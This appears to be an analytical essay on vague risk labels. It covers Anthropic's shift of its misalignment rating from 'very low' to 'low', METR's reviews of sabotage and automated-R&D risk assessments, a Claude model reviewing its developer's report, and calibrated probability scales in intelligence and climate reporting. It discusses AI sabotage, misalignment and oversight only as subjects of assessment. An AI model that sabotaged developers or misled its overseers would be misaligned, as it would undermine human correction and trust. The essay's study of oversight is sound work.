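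So the risk could rise without the label changing. A reader who remembered only "very low" would have missed the increase, and wouldn't have known how much further the risk had to rise before Anthropic would call it "low".

The next change came on June 25, when Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. A system card is a long document about a model's abilities and risks, which Anthropic releases with each major model. The summary had described alignment risk as "low" when it should have been "very low", as in the body. A similar error in a vulnerability report would be easy to spot, since a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.5 can't be Critical. In the system card, both words looked plausible, so anyone who read only the summary had no reason to doubt it.

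Seven weeks later, Anthropic raised the official level to "low" in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, while adding that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". In September, Anthropic repeated the new level in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and attributed the change to increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

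It isn't contradictory to think that an argument supports "very low" and still choose "low", because the argument may be wrong. Suppose that Anthropic's arguments imply a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that they are badly mistaken, in which case the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

or about eleven times what the arguments imply. These numbers are invented, but they show how an incident can raise the risk by making the arguments less trustworthy, even if it doesn't refute any particular step. How much doubt should change a label also depends on which mistake would do more harm.

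The word "low" doesn't convey any of this. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported the change and the cybersecurity incidents behind it, but not Anthropic's view that its arguments probably still supported the old level. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* included that view, but concluded that Anthropic had "raised the number" because of uncertainty and not new evidence. The rating is a word, not a number, and the disclosures were new evidence, at least about how much the company might be missing.

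Anthropic also revised an old label in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February had rated one of the risks from chemical and biological weapons as very low. Anthropic now says the risk in February was low, because it has since discovered a gap in its safeguards that was open at the time. This change is easier to assess than the one for misalignment, because a reader can look at the gap and decide whether it justifies a higher level.

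### Is any level defined?

Anthropic introduced these reports in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, and described them there as reports that "quantify risk". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the August report's definitions one by one. They distinguish, for example, known misalignment from unknown, and misalignment that appears in many situations from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. None of the definitions he discusses marks the boundary between "very low" and "low". He doubts that the levels have a strict definition, so he expects the conclusion to be "kind of vibey".

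The report does explain what the levels are levels of. Risk is the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds (known, unknown and pervasive, unknown and dependent on context) and breaks down the risk from each:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented

This structure is useful because it separates judgments that a single label would combine. But Anthropic expresses many of those judgments as verbal labels too. It calls severe pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about "very unlikely", and says catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

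A reader who took these words as laypeople do in health studies would get an alarming result. With "unlikely" at 18%, "very unlikely" would be about 9%. With "likely" at 72%, 28% of the harm would remain even if "somewhat likely" meant as much. Multiplying the two gives

0.09 × 0.28 ≈ 0.025

To calculate the risk, we would still have to multiply by the expected harm if such misalignment occurs, which could be small. But if a catastrophe were certain to follow unless someone prevented it, the risk would be about 1 in 40, which few people would call very low. Anthropic presumably means something far smaller, but readers have to estimate the number themselves because "very low" isn't defined numerically, as severity ratings are in CVSS.

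The words also have to be consistent with each other. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic calls the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low". If that risk is part of the total, the total can't be "very low". Anthropic uses the claim to justify analyzing only misalignment that arises by accident, so its "very low" may cover only that part. If so, it has left out a risk that it rates higher than the one it kept. Anthropic may have used "low" more loosely in that claim than in its overall rating, but outsiders can't tell without a definition.

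Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic does give numbers. According to Mowshowitz, its chapter on new kinds of biological weapons puts the probability that a given group tries to make one at 1 to 10%, that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10%, and that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident at 5 to 20% per decade. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. The overall estimates he reports run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, ten times as high at both ends, as they would be if there were about ten such groups.

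These estimates differ by a factor of 400, and they give the likelihood of a catastrophe without defining "low". But they let readers disagree much more precisely than "very unlikely" does. Mowshowitz, for example, can object that 5 to 20% is far too low for the last step and that a 2% risk per decade would be very important to contain.

For a third risk, that AI could dangerously speed up research and development, Anthropic writes that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". This is an honest reason for not giving a number, but Sherman Kent's colleagues also disagreed about the odds when they agreed on the phrase "a serious possibility". Official probability scales were meant to prevent this. A company whose staff can't agree on one number could still publish the range of their estimates.

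### METR accepts one "very low" and questions another

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 in which Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted this conclusion for the risk that the model would sabotage its developers' work or act on its own in similar ways. METR thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in places.

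The other assessment, in the February Risk Report, was about whether Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different risks. Sabotage requires a model to act against its developers, but automated research could be dangerous even if the model did exactly what they asked, because it could make technology advance too fast. Good evidence that a model is unlikely to turn against its developers is therefore of little use in judging how fast it can do research.

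METR objected mainly to the support for the second "very low". In an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR indicated that it would probably have disagreed with the level on the report's evidence alone, but it also pointed to evidence that had appeared since. A level can be right even when the argument for it is inadequate, so the proper response to an inadequate argument is to ask for better evidence rather than declare the level wrong.

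By August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, with less confidence than before. Outside readers disagree on whether the level had changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, describes it as staying at "low", while METR gives the February conclusion as "very low". Anthropic may have changed the level between February and August.

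METR also reviewed the August section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the process. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

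Reviewers who see only the report can check whether its arguments support the label, but not whether the company left out facts that would undermine it. Someone has to compare the report with the company's records to find such omissions, and in August Anthropic gave this job to a Claude model.

### Claude reviews the draft

According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to its internal Slack channels, documents and codebase, and asked the model whether the draft report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic published it in the report.

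Claude first disclosed its conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It then called the section candid and largely faithful, criticised parts of it, and described how Anthropic had chosen the risk level. Some of these judgments were much better supported than others.

| Claude's judgment | Support, as The Next Web reports it | What an outside reader can check |
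|---|---|---|
| The section is candid and largely faithful | Comparison with internal records | Very little, because the records are private |
| One part is "more reassuring than the full record supports" | A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training failed repeatedly, and some evaluations leaked into the training data | The report's own account of the training-data failures |
| "The public record is poorer for its absence", about an incident that Anthropic redacted in full | Claude thought the incident among the most informative about alignment, and thought Anthropic could have published an abstract version | That something is missing, but not whether it matters |
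| The decision to raise the level "was genuinely contested inside the company" | Senior people argued on both sides | Nothing, without their arguments |

"More reassuring than the full record supports" is the best supported of these. It implies that a report should be no more reassuring than the evidence behind it. Mowshowitz notes that Claude's review refers to two specific sections. In one, Anthropic argues that its tests make unknown pervasive misalignment unlikely, and in the other it describes repeatedly training models on material it had meant to exclude. A reader can compare the two and decide whether the failures weaken the argument.

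Readers can't tell from the phrase, though, how much too reassuring the text is. The failures might justify an extra sentence of warning, a different word from "unlikely" for that claim, or even a change to the overall risk level.

The judgment about the missing incident is harder to assess. Claude had read about the incident and the public has not, so readers must trust a Claude model's opinion of what is informative about Claude models. Declaring this conflict of interest warns readers about it but doesn't remove it. Claude criticised its developer and Anthropic published the criticism, which is some evidence that the review wasn't a formality. It is weak evidence that the overall verdict of "largely faithful" is right, since a lenient reviewer could also find a few faults.

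A model reads much faster than a person, so twenty-four minutes is less of a problem than it sounds. A bigger worry is that the faults a model finds can change between runs, as many did when Tal and colleagues had Claude models check code. Anthropic could repeat the review with the same access to see whether it produces the same criticisms.

Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair but published the report anyway, saying that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. The reply is candid but odd for a safety report, because if the company agrees that a passage is too reassuring, readers who skip the review at the end of the section will still read that passage unchanged.

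The cybersecurity commentary calls the risk levels "the least interesting content in the document" and prefers the descriptions of incidents, which make specific claims that could be proved false. That is a sensible approach to a 186-page report. But The Next Web notes that most coverage led with the change in the misalignment rating, so the rating reached the most people even though it is the least specific claim in the report.

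Mowshowitz thinks even "low" is too mild, and is inclined to call the risk "medium". He disagrees partly on substance, because he finds several of Anthropic's arguments weaker than he expected and would also count harm that a model causes incidentally while pursuing some other goal. The disagreement may also be partly about words, because he has no definition of "medium" either. The senior people who argued over the level inside Anthropic may have had the same difficulty. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 could still disagree about whether to call it "low" or "very low", and more evidence about the models wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

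## Can a label be chosen without a value judgment?

If evidence alone can't settle whether a risk is "low" or "very low", the writer must choose between the words on some other basis. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether that basis has to be a value judgment, meaning a judgment about what is good or bad and how much it matters.

### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that value judgments are part of the scientific method. He reasons that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

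The same reasoning lies behind the rule that "error" is a better label than "concern" when its expected cost is lower. Suppose that a false "error" costs 1 and that softening a real error to a "concern" costs 4. The units don't matter, because only the ratio affects the choice. If p is the probability of a real error, "error" is the better label when

1 − p < 4p, so p > 1/5 = 0.2

If the weights are reversed, so that wrongly writing "error" is four times as bad as writing "concern" about a real error, then "error" is better only when 4(1 − p) < p, which means p must exceed 0.8. A reviewer who thinks there is an even chance of a real error should therefore write "error" in the first case and "concern" in the second, on the same evidence.

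A reviewer can have a threshold for writing "error" without ever considering the harm its mistakes do. If a false "error" does harm F and a missed one does harm S, the best threshold is F/(F + S). Suppose a model writes "error" whenever its internal confidence exceeds 0.4, and "concern" otherwise. Those labels would be best if a missed error did 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as much harm as a false one, even if nobody chose that ratio. Rudner similarly argues that a full account of accepting a hypothesis has to include a decision about the consequences of being wrong, though he doesn't claim that every scientist weighs them consciously.

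Strictly speaking, a reviewer can choose a label without a value judgment. Magnus (2018) describes a "randomizer reply", in which someone facing two options flips a coin. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, points out that convenience can also settle a choice, as when climate scientists add a process to their model because they already have the computer code for it. But flipping a coin can do other people more harm than choosing a label by weighing the consequences. If there is an even chance of a real error, and a false alarm does 1 unit of harm while a missed error does 4, the coin has an expected harm of 1.25, compared with 0.5 for writing "error".

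### Leaving the decision to the reader

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, draws the opposite conclusion from Rudner's argument. He argues that if accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. In his example, scientists have tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. How serious a mistake would be depends on whether the vaccine will be given to children or to pet monkeys, and the hypothesis that the batch is free of active virus doesn't specify which.

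Suppose, with invented numbers, that the batch is 99% likely to be safe. If giving a child a bad vaccine is 999 times as bad as throwing away a good one, the doctor needs a probability above 0.999 and should reject the batch. If the ratio for monkeys is only 9, the vet needs a probability above 0.9 and should use it. Both can use the 99% figure, but neither "safe" nor "unsafe" is the right verdict for both. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't solve this, because it is too strict for everyone else.

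One label may not suit every reader of a report, because readers may need different thresholds for treating something as an error. If the mismatch in the drug trial has a 50% chance of being a real error, researchers revising their own draft might use a threshold of 20% and treat it as one, while an editor deciding whether to announce it publicly might use 80% and wait. If the report gives only the word "error", the editor can't recover the probability.

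Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 0.99, he argues, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.99, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answers that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. But Jeffrey considers this objection among the strongest against his view. He also admits that his account doesn't resemble science as we know it, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability. He says these difficulties might defeat his own position, but they wouldn't show that Rudner is right.

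Parker mentions a possible defence of Jeffrey, suggested by the philosopher Eric Winsberg. Jeffrey assumes that people always have precise degrees of belief, which their bets can reveal, so a scientist with such a belief doesn't need to accept a further hypothesis about it. This is plausible for a gambler but less so for an AI reviewer. The reviewer's stated confidence often differs from its internal confidence, so when it writes "50%", it is making an estimate that could be wrong.

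Even so, a wrong probability can do much less harm than a wrong threshold. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 15%, but the report gives 25%. A reader with a threshold of 0.2 will treat the finding as an error, with an expected loss of 0.85. Treating it as a concern would have had an expected loss of 0.15 × 4 = 0.60, so the inaccurate number adds 0.25. Now suppose the probability of an error is 50% and the reviewer applies the 0.8 threshold on this reader's behalf. The reader gets "concern", with an expected loss of 2, when "error" would have had an expected loss of 0.5, so the wrong threshold adds 1.5. Rudner is right that reporting a number doesn't remove every judgment, but the judgment that remains can be a smaller one.

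### Whose costs should count?

Rudner meant his argument to apply even to a perfect scientist. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, tests this by imagining a scientist who reasons without bias and knows all the available evidence. In Dressel's model, the scientist gives a weight T, between 0 and 1, to the consequences for science and 1 − T to the consequences for everyone else.

Suppose that a false "error" and a missed error each cost science 1, but cost patients 1 and 7. With T = 1, patients don't count, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. With T = 0.5, the costs are

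false "error": 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

missed error: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4

and the threshold falls to 0.2.

Dressel concludes that a perfect scientist need not consider ethical or social values, because the scientist can always choose T = 1. One could object that ignoring patients is itself a value judgment. Dressel replies that ignoring a consequence is different from causing it. For example, a funding agency may ignore what a rejection does to an applicant's career, but it may not set out to damage that career. He accepts that T = 1 presupposes that scientists may ignore such consequences, but thinks this only restates the ideal of value-free science.

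Dressel also thinks that scientists should sometimes use a lower T. For labels, this matters more than whether anything forces scientists to do so. A reviewer can judge a drug trial without considering patients, but that is hard to justify if doctors will use the reviewer's label to decide whether to keep prescribing the drug.

### Fixed scales and careful hedges

Jeffrey's solution works only if experts can report whatever probability they think the evidence supports. Many organisations instead ask experts to choose from a fixed list of terms. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, argues that fitting one's beliefs to such a scale requires value judgments. On the UN climate panel's scale, for instance, "about as likely as not" covers 33 to 66% and "likely" covers 66 to 100%. If a scientist's evidence supports a range of 60 to 75%, neither term fits. "Likely"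 might overstate the probability and "about as likely as not" might understate it, so the scientist has to consider which mistake would be worse.

Suppose a scientist's evidence puts the probability of an outcome between 88 and 95%. "Likely" is correct for that whole range, because it covers everything above 66%, but a reader may take it to mean 70%. "Very likely" is more informative but starts at 90%, so it could be wrong. The scientist has to decide whether the more informative label is worth the risk of being wrong.

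Steele also defends Rudner's claim about stated probabilities by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. A scientist's private belief may affect nobody, but publishing a probability can do harm because people act on it.

However, a coarse scale can also limit the influence of values. Parker gives the example of choices scientists make when building climate models. Almost any change to a model alters an exact probability calculated from it, but a small change usually leaves a claim in the same category. If a reviewer's preferences push an estimate from 75 to 80%, it is still "likely". Near a boundary, the scale increases their influence, since a push from 64 to 68% changes the word.

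The philosopher Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can avoid these value judgments by hedging each claim until the evidence establishes it beyond reasonable doubt. Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, illustrate this approach with a scientist who is 70% confident that a pollutant is toxic. The scientist shouldn't call it toxic, but can say that it is likely to be. With less evidence, the scientist might say only that it could be toxic, or that nobody knows. For the drug trial, the hedged claim would be "the two counts differ and the report does not explain why", which is about as certain as anything in a review can be.

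Parker describes a reply by the philosopher Heather Douglas, who develops Rudner's point. She argues that estimates of uncertainty are themselves uncertain, so anyone who offers one makes an implicit value judgment that the remaining doubt is too small to matter. The reply is convincing when applied to "there is a 65% chance of an error", but much less so for "the two counts differ", which anyone can confirm by reading two lines.

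Hedging can also do harm. If a reviewer is 95% sure that someone invented patients in a trial but writes only that two counts differ, doctors may keep relying on the trial. How much to hedge depends on whether a false alarm or a missed warning would be worse, which is the question Rudner raised. A reviewer can avoid some value judgments by claiming less, as Betz proposes, but that doesn't mean claiming less is always the right choice.

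Blessenohl and Sarikaya explore a third option, which is to say whatever will make the reader's beliefs most accurate. One measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a reader's degree of belief and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the scientist is 70% confident, a reader who also believes the claim to a degree of 0.7 has an expected inaccuracy of

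0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

If a scientist puts the probability of a claim at 0.7, the expected squared error of a reader's estimate is lowest at 0.7 and rises to 0.25 at 0.5 or 0.9. The scientist should therefore choose words that bring the reader close to 0.7. "Likely" would suit the average layperson, who takes it to mean 72%.

Under Blessenohl and Sarikaya's rule, choosing a word is mostly a question of how readers interpret it, which surveys can answer. But readers interpret words differently, so the best word for one may mislead another, and someone has to decide which reader's accurate understanding matters more. Blessenohl and Sarikaya also acknowledge that their rule seems to require scientists to lie whenever a lie would make policymakers' beliefs more accurate.

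### Words that describe and evaluate

Some labels contain a value judgment in their meaning. Calling a driver "reckless" describes them as taking a serious risk and criticises them for it. Philosophers call such ideas thick concepts, a term Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. Calling an action "wrong", by contrast, evaluates it but conveys little about what happened.

Philosophers disagree about whether the description in a thick concept can be separated from the evaluation. If it can, "reckless" means something like "took a serious risk without good reason, which is bad", and a reporter could keep the description and drop the criticism. But "serious" and "good reason" are evaluative too. A purely factual replacement, such as "drove past a school at 60 miles an hour", would include an ambulance driver on an emergency call and leave out a surgeon who operated drunk. Without the evaluation,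 it is hard to see what all reckless acts have in common.

This is a real difficulty, but it doesn't prove that description and value judgment can't be separated. It may show only that the description is long and vague. For a limited purpose, people can also replace the thick word with a narrower factual one. For example, a speed limit doesn't define recklessness, but it allows a police officer to report a driver's speed and leave a court to decide whether the driving was reckless.

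According to Magnus, Hilary Putnam argued that sciences that use thick concepts undercut the distinction between fact and value. Magnus points out that such arguments often apply to only some sciences. Similarly, Putnam's argument doesn't apply to a reviewer who writes only that the text has 412 patients and the table has 421, but it does apply once the reviewer uses a label such as "error".

Calling something an "error" can be a fairly mild value judgment. If the groups in a trial report don't add up to the stated total, calling the total an error means it is incorrect by the rules of arithmetic, which everyone accepts, and no moral question has to be settled first. The label is more contentious when it implies that a radiologist should have seen a faint shadow, because doctors can reasonably disagree about that.

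"Negligent" is much harder to apply without a value judgment. The test in the court ruling that Brady quotes is whether a doctor used reasonable skill and care. Suppose we know that a typist swapped two digits in the drug trial and that nobody compared the text with the table before publication. We would still have to decide whether a reasonable research team would have made that comparison, given how long it takes and what a wrong count could lead to.

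Jeffrey's solution of stating a probability doesn't remove the value judgment here, because "negligent" is still an evaluation in "there is a 70% chance that the team was negligent". A reviewer could instead write that there is a 70% chance that nobody compared the text with the table, and quote any rule that required the comparison. Readers could then decide whether the omission was negligent.

### Removing a judgment or stating it

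Separating the facts from the judgment can mean removing the judgment or stating it openly. A reviewer can sometimes remove it by reporting only the finding, or the finding and a probability. But if it lists 200 mismatches without labels, its readers have to work out which ones matter, and they may know less about clinical trials than the reviewer does. Stamenkovic (2023) argues more moderately that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, but need not eliminate it.

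Rudner thought scientists should state their value judgments, because making them unconsciously or haphazardly leaves part of the scientific method out of control. In his view, objectivity requires scientists to be precise about which value judgments they make and which others they could have made. For a label, that means giving the evidence, the probability, the threshold and the reason for the threshold. The threshold may still be a bad one, or a model may give a threshold of 0.2 and label its findings by some other rule, but readers can discover both faults more easily when the threshold is in writing.

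In the drug trial, a reviewer could report the two counts and estimate an even chance that one of them is wrong. It could also explain that it chose "error" because it assumed that missing a real error would be four times as harmful as a false alarm. An editor who thinks a false alarm would be four times as harmful as a missed error could then raise the threshold for "error" to 0.8 and change the label to "concern" without repeating the review.

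## How do professions tie labels to written criteria, and does it work?

Explaining the threshold behind every label makes a report long, so professions that write many reports often publish their thresholds in advance. A writer can then use one word, and a reader can look it up. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists assign each word a range of probabilities. Researchers who assess medical trials answer set questions, and a rule turns the answers into a label. Drug regulators define separate scales for two things that readers easily confuse.

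### A range of probabilities for each word

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives analysts seven terms for likelihood in its directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Later amendments have not changed the scale. Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a similar "probability yardstick" in the early 2000s, and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives an updated version. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the likelihood scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate panel.

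| US intelligence | UK intelligence | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
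| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

A 40% chance is "unlikely" for an American intelligence analyst, a "realistic possibility" for a British one and "about as likely as not" for a climate scientist. A reader who applies one scale to a report that uses another will sometimes badly misjudge the probability.

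The ranges also fit together differently. The American ranges meet end to end. The British ranges are approximate and have gaps between them, so a 78% chance falls between "likely" and "highly likely", and an exactly even chance has no term. The climate panel's ranges overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues call the boundaries "fuzzy" and advise authors to give a range such as 90–95%, without any of the terms, when they have enough information.

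Fixed ranges make it possible to check a writer's calibration. If an American analyst calls 40 events "likely", roughly 22 to 32 of them should happen. The office of Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment encourages this sort of check by asking for every judgment to be falsifiable, with a hypothesis, a probability word and a timeframe (PHIA, 2025). That partly answers Sherman Kent's complaint that no outcome could prove "may well" wrong. The climate panel's "likely" is harder to prove wrong because its range extends to 100%. An author whose "likely" outcomes happened 38 times out of 40 would have followed the panel's scale but could have told readers much more.

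### Likelihood and confidence

All three organisations distinguish the probability of an event from confidence in the evidence behind that probability. Suppose one analyst finds that 70 of 100 similar troop build-ups led to an attack, and another finds that seven of ten did. Both estimate a 70% chance and write "likely". If three more build-ups then end without an attack, the first estimate falls to 70/103, or 68%, which is still "likely", but the second falls to 7/13, or 54%, which is a "roughly even chance" on the American scale. A reader planning months ahead would want to know how much evidence is behind the label.

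British analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or changeable the situation is. The climate panel uses five levels of confidence, based on how strong the evidence is and how far it agrees.

In an earlier version of the panel's confidence scale, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, according to the National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010). An author who thought a claim 80% probable could have written either "high confidence" or "likely", and readers could reasonably have taken the two scales for one. Mastrandrea and colleagues dropped the numbers from the confidence scale and told authors that confidence should not be interpreted as a probability. They also told authors to assign a likelihood only when confidence is high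 or very high, and allowed them to leave that confidence unstated. Only readers who know this rule can tell that "likely" on its own in a climate report implies strong evidence.

American intelligence agencies have had trouble tying confidence levels to written criteria, according to a 2019 paper that the government later released (National Intelligence University, 2024). The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which turned out to be badly wrong, gave confidence levels without explaining them. A 2007 version of Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 then required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels. The agencies mostly agreed on the words "high", "moderate" and "low" but not on the criteria for each. They all gave most weight to source quality, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of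 deception. Most reports seem to have defaulted to "moderate".

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence now bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confused the two. This prevents some misreadings, but its directive still doesn't define the three confidence levels. The two scales also aren't independent. A National Intelligence University paper gives the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, then expresses low confidence in that judgment. The paper calls this nonsensical, and it is hard to see how poor evidence could justify near certainty.

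### Do readers follow the scales?

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) report several experiments in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. In the first, they asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois what the panel's authors meant by the probability words in 13 sentences. For each sentence, participants gave a best estimate and the lowest and highest values the authors might have had in mind. One group saw no definitions, while another saw the panel's table of definitions and could reopen it at any time.

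The table made little difference. The researchers counted an answer as consistent if the participant's lowest and highest values were both within the official range. For the four main words, 6% of answers were consistent without the table and 13.5% with it. For "very likely", the figures were 3% and 6%.

This is a strict test, since someone who took "very likely" to mean 88 to 99% would have counted as only "partially consistent". Some of the sentences were also needlessly confusing, because the researchers reworded four of them to get enough examples of "unlikely", which produced statements such as "it is unlikely that there has not been significant" warming. But the participants' best estimates also fell outside the official ranges very often, always on the side nearer to 50%.

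Budescu, Por and colleagues then ran a much larger test, reported in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences. Half of the participants could consult the IPCC's table, and the others saw the range printed next to each word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In a summary of the results, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016), Budescu puts the number of valid responses at almost 11,000.

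When readers had only the table, about 27% of their estimates fell within the official range, compared with 40% when the numbers were in the text. The improvement was largest for the extreme terms. The share of answers consistent with the official range rose from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely", which most people had taken to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University. Printing the numbers also made interpretations more similar across languages. This matters for a UN body because *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers' interpretations are further from the official ranges than British readers' are.

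The table had so little effect partly because participants in the 2014 survey opened it only one time in eight. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, therefore tested more convenient ways to provide the numbers. They gave 924 people eight statements from American intelligence reports. The ICD 203 ranges appeared in a linked table, in a note that popped up when the mouse hovered over the probability word, in brackets in the text, or not at all.

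They measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15%, and the directive says 5 to 20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points and together span 19, so

overlap = 10 / 19 ≈ 53%

| Where the numbers were | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| Linked table | 39% | 64% |
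| Pop-up note | 40% | 65% |
| Brackets in the text | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people with a linked table opened it, and they used it for about two of the eight statements. A similar share used the pop-up note, although the instructions pointed it out. Even among people who used these aids at least once, the average overlap was 44% for the table and 49% for the note. A writer who wants readers to know what "likely" means should therefore put the range next to the word.

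However, the bracketed range more or less gave readers the answer to the question. Their success shows that they noticed the numbers and mostly accepted them as the authors' meaning. Neither experiment tested whether readers then made better decisions. Even with the range printed in the text, 18% of their best estimates fell outside it. Budescu and colleagues attribute such answers partly to motivated reasoning, in which people adjust a forecast to fit what they already believe.

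The way a range is written can also affect how well readers understand it. Wintle and colleagues cite research by Harris and others in which readers understood "66–100%" better than "greater than 66%", perhaps because the second form doesn't show how high the range goes.

### Should the words fit the readers?

Readers understood the terms on the American scale, ICD 203, much better than those on the climate panel's scale, even when they weren't shown the numerical ranges. One reason is that the American ranges are closer to ordinary usage. For example, 85% falls within the ICD 203 range for "very likely" but outside the panel's.

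Budescu therefore wants the panel to change its definitions. He and his colleagues used American participants' answers to find the ranges that best matched everyday meanings, then tested those ranges on Australian and British participants. About 40% of the answers fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. That gain is about as large as the one from printing the numbers, and it doesn't require readers to learn anything. He also recommends ranges that don't overlap, a printed range beside every term, and permission for authors to narrow it. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, authors with good evidence could write "likely (65–75%)".

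Matching labels to ordinary usage is hardest at the extremes of the scale. Ordinary readers use "very likely" for a wide range of probabilities, but climate scientists often need to distinguish 90% from 99%. Wintle and colleagues suggest that some words may have to be reserved for these narrow ranges, whatever readers take them to mean. A report can do this and still follow ordinary usage elsewhere, because readers can get the intended meaning from the printed range where ordinary usage is too loose.

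### The objection of false precision

The UK government writes "likely" instead of "55%" so that intelligence judgments don't look overly precise, since most of them don't rest on quantitative data. American agencies have hesitated to use percentages for similar reasons. According to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main report series in January 1976. The agency also used letters to rate confidence in the sources, but later discontinued the trial.

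A longer trial in Canada had a better result. Wintle and colleagues describe an intelligence unit where, from 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes encouraged analysts to put numbers beside probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts objected at first, especially to percentages, because they feared readers would think someone had measured the probability scientifically. They got used to the numbers, and Barnes reported that the numbers drew more attention to the judgments. He was describing his own project, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it shows that the practice can last for years in a working agency.

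Printing a range largely meets the objection because it shows how rough an estimate is. The remaining difficulty, which Steele raised, is that the evidence may not fit any of the standard ranges. In that case, it is better to print the analyst's own range without a verbal label.

Fixing a probability range for each term doesn't help anyone decide which range the evidence supports. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors for a "traceable account" of their reasoning, and suggest that each team member write down an estimate before the group discussion. Written estimates would have exposed the disagreement among Kent's colleagues before they settled on "a serious possibility".

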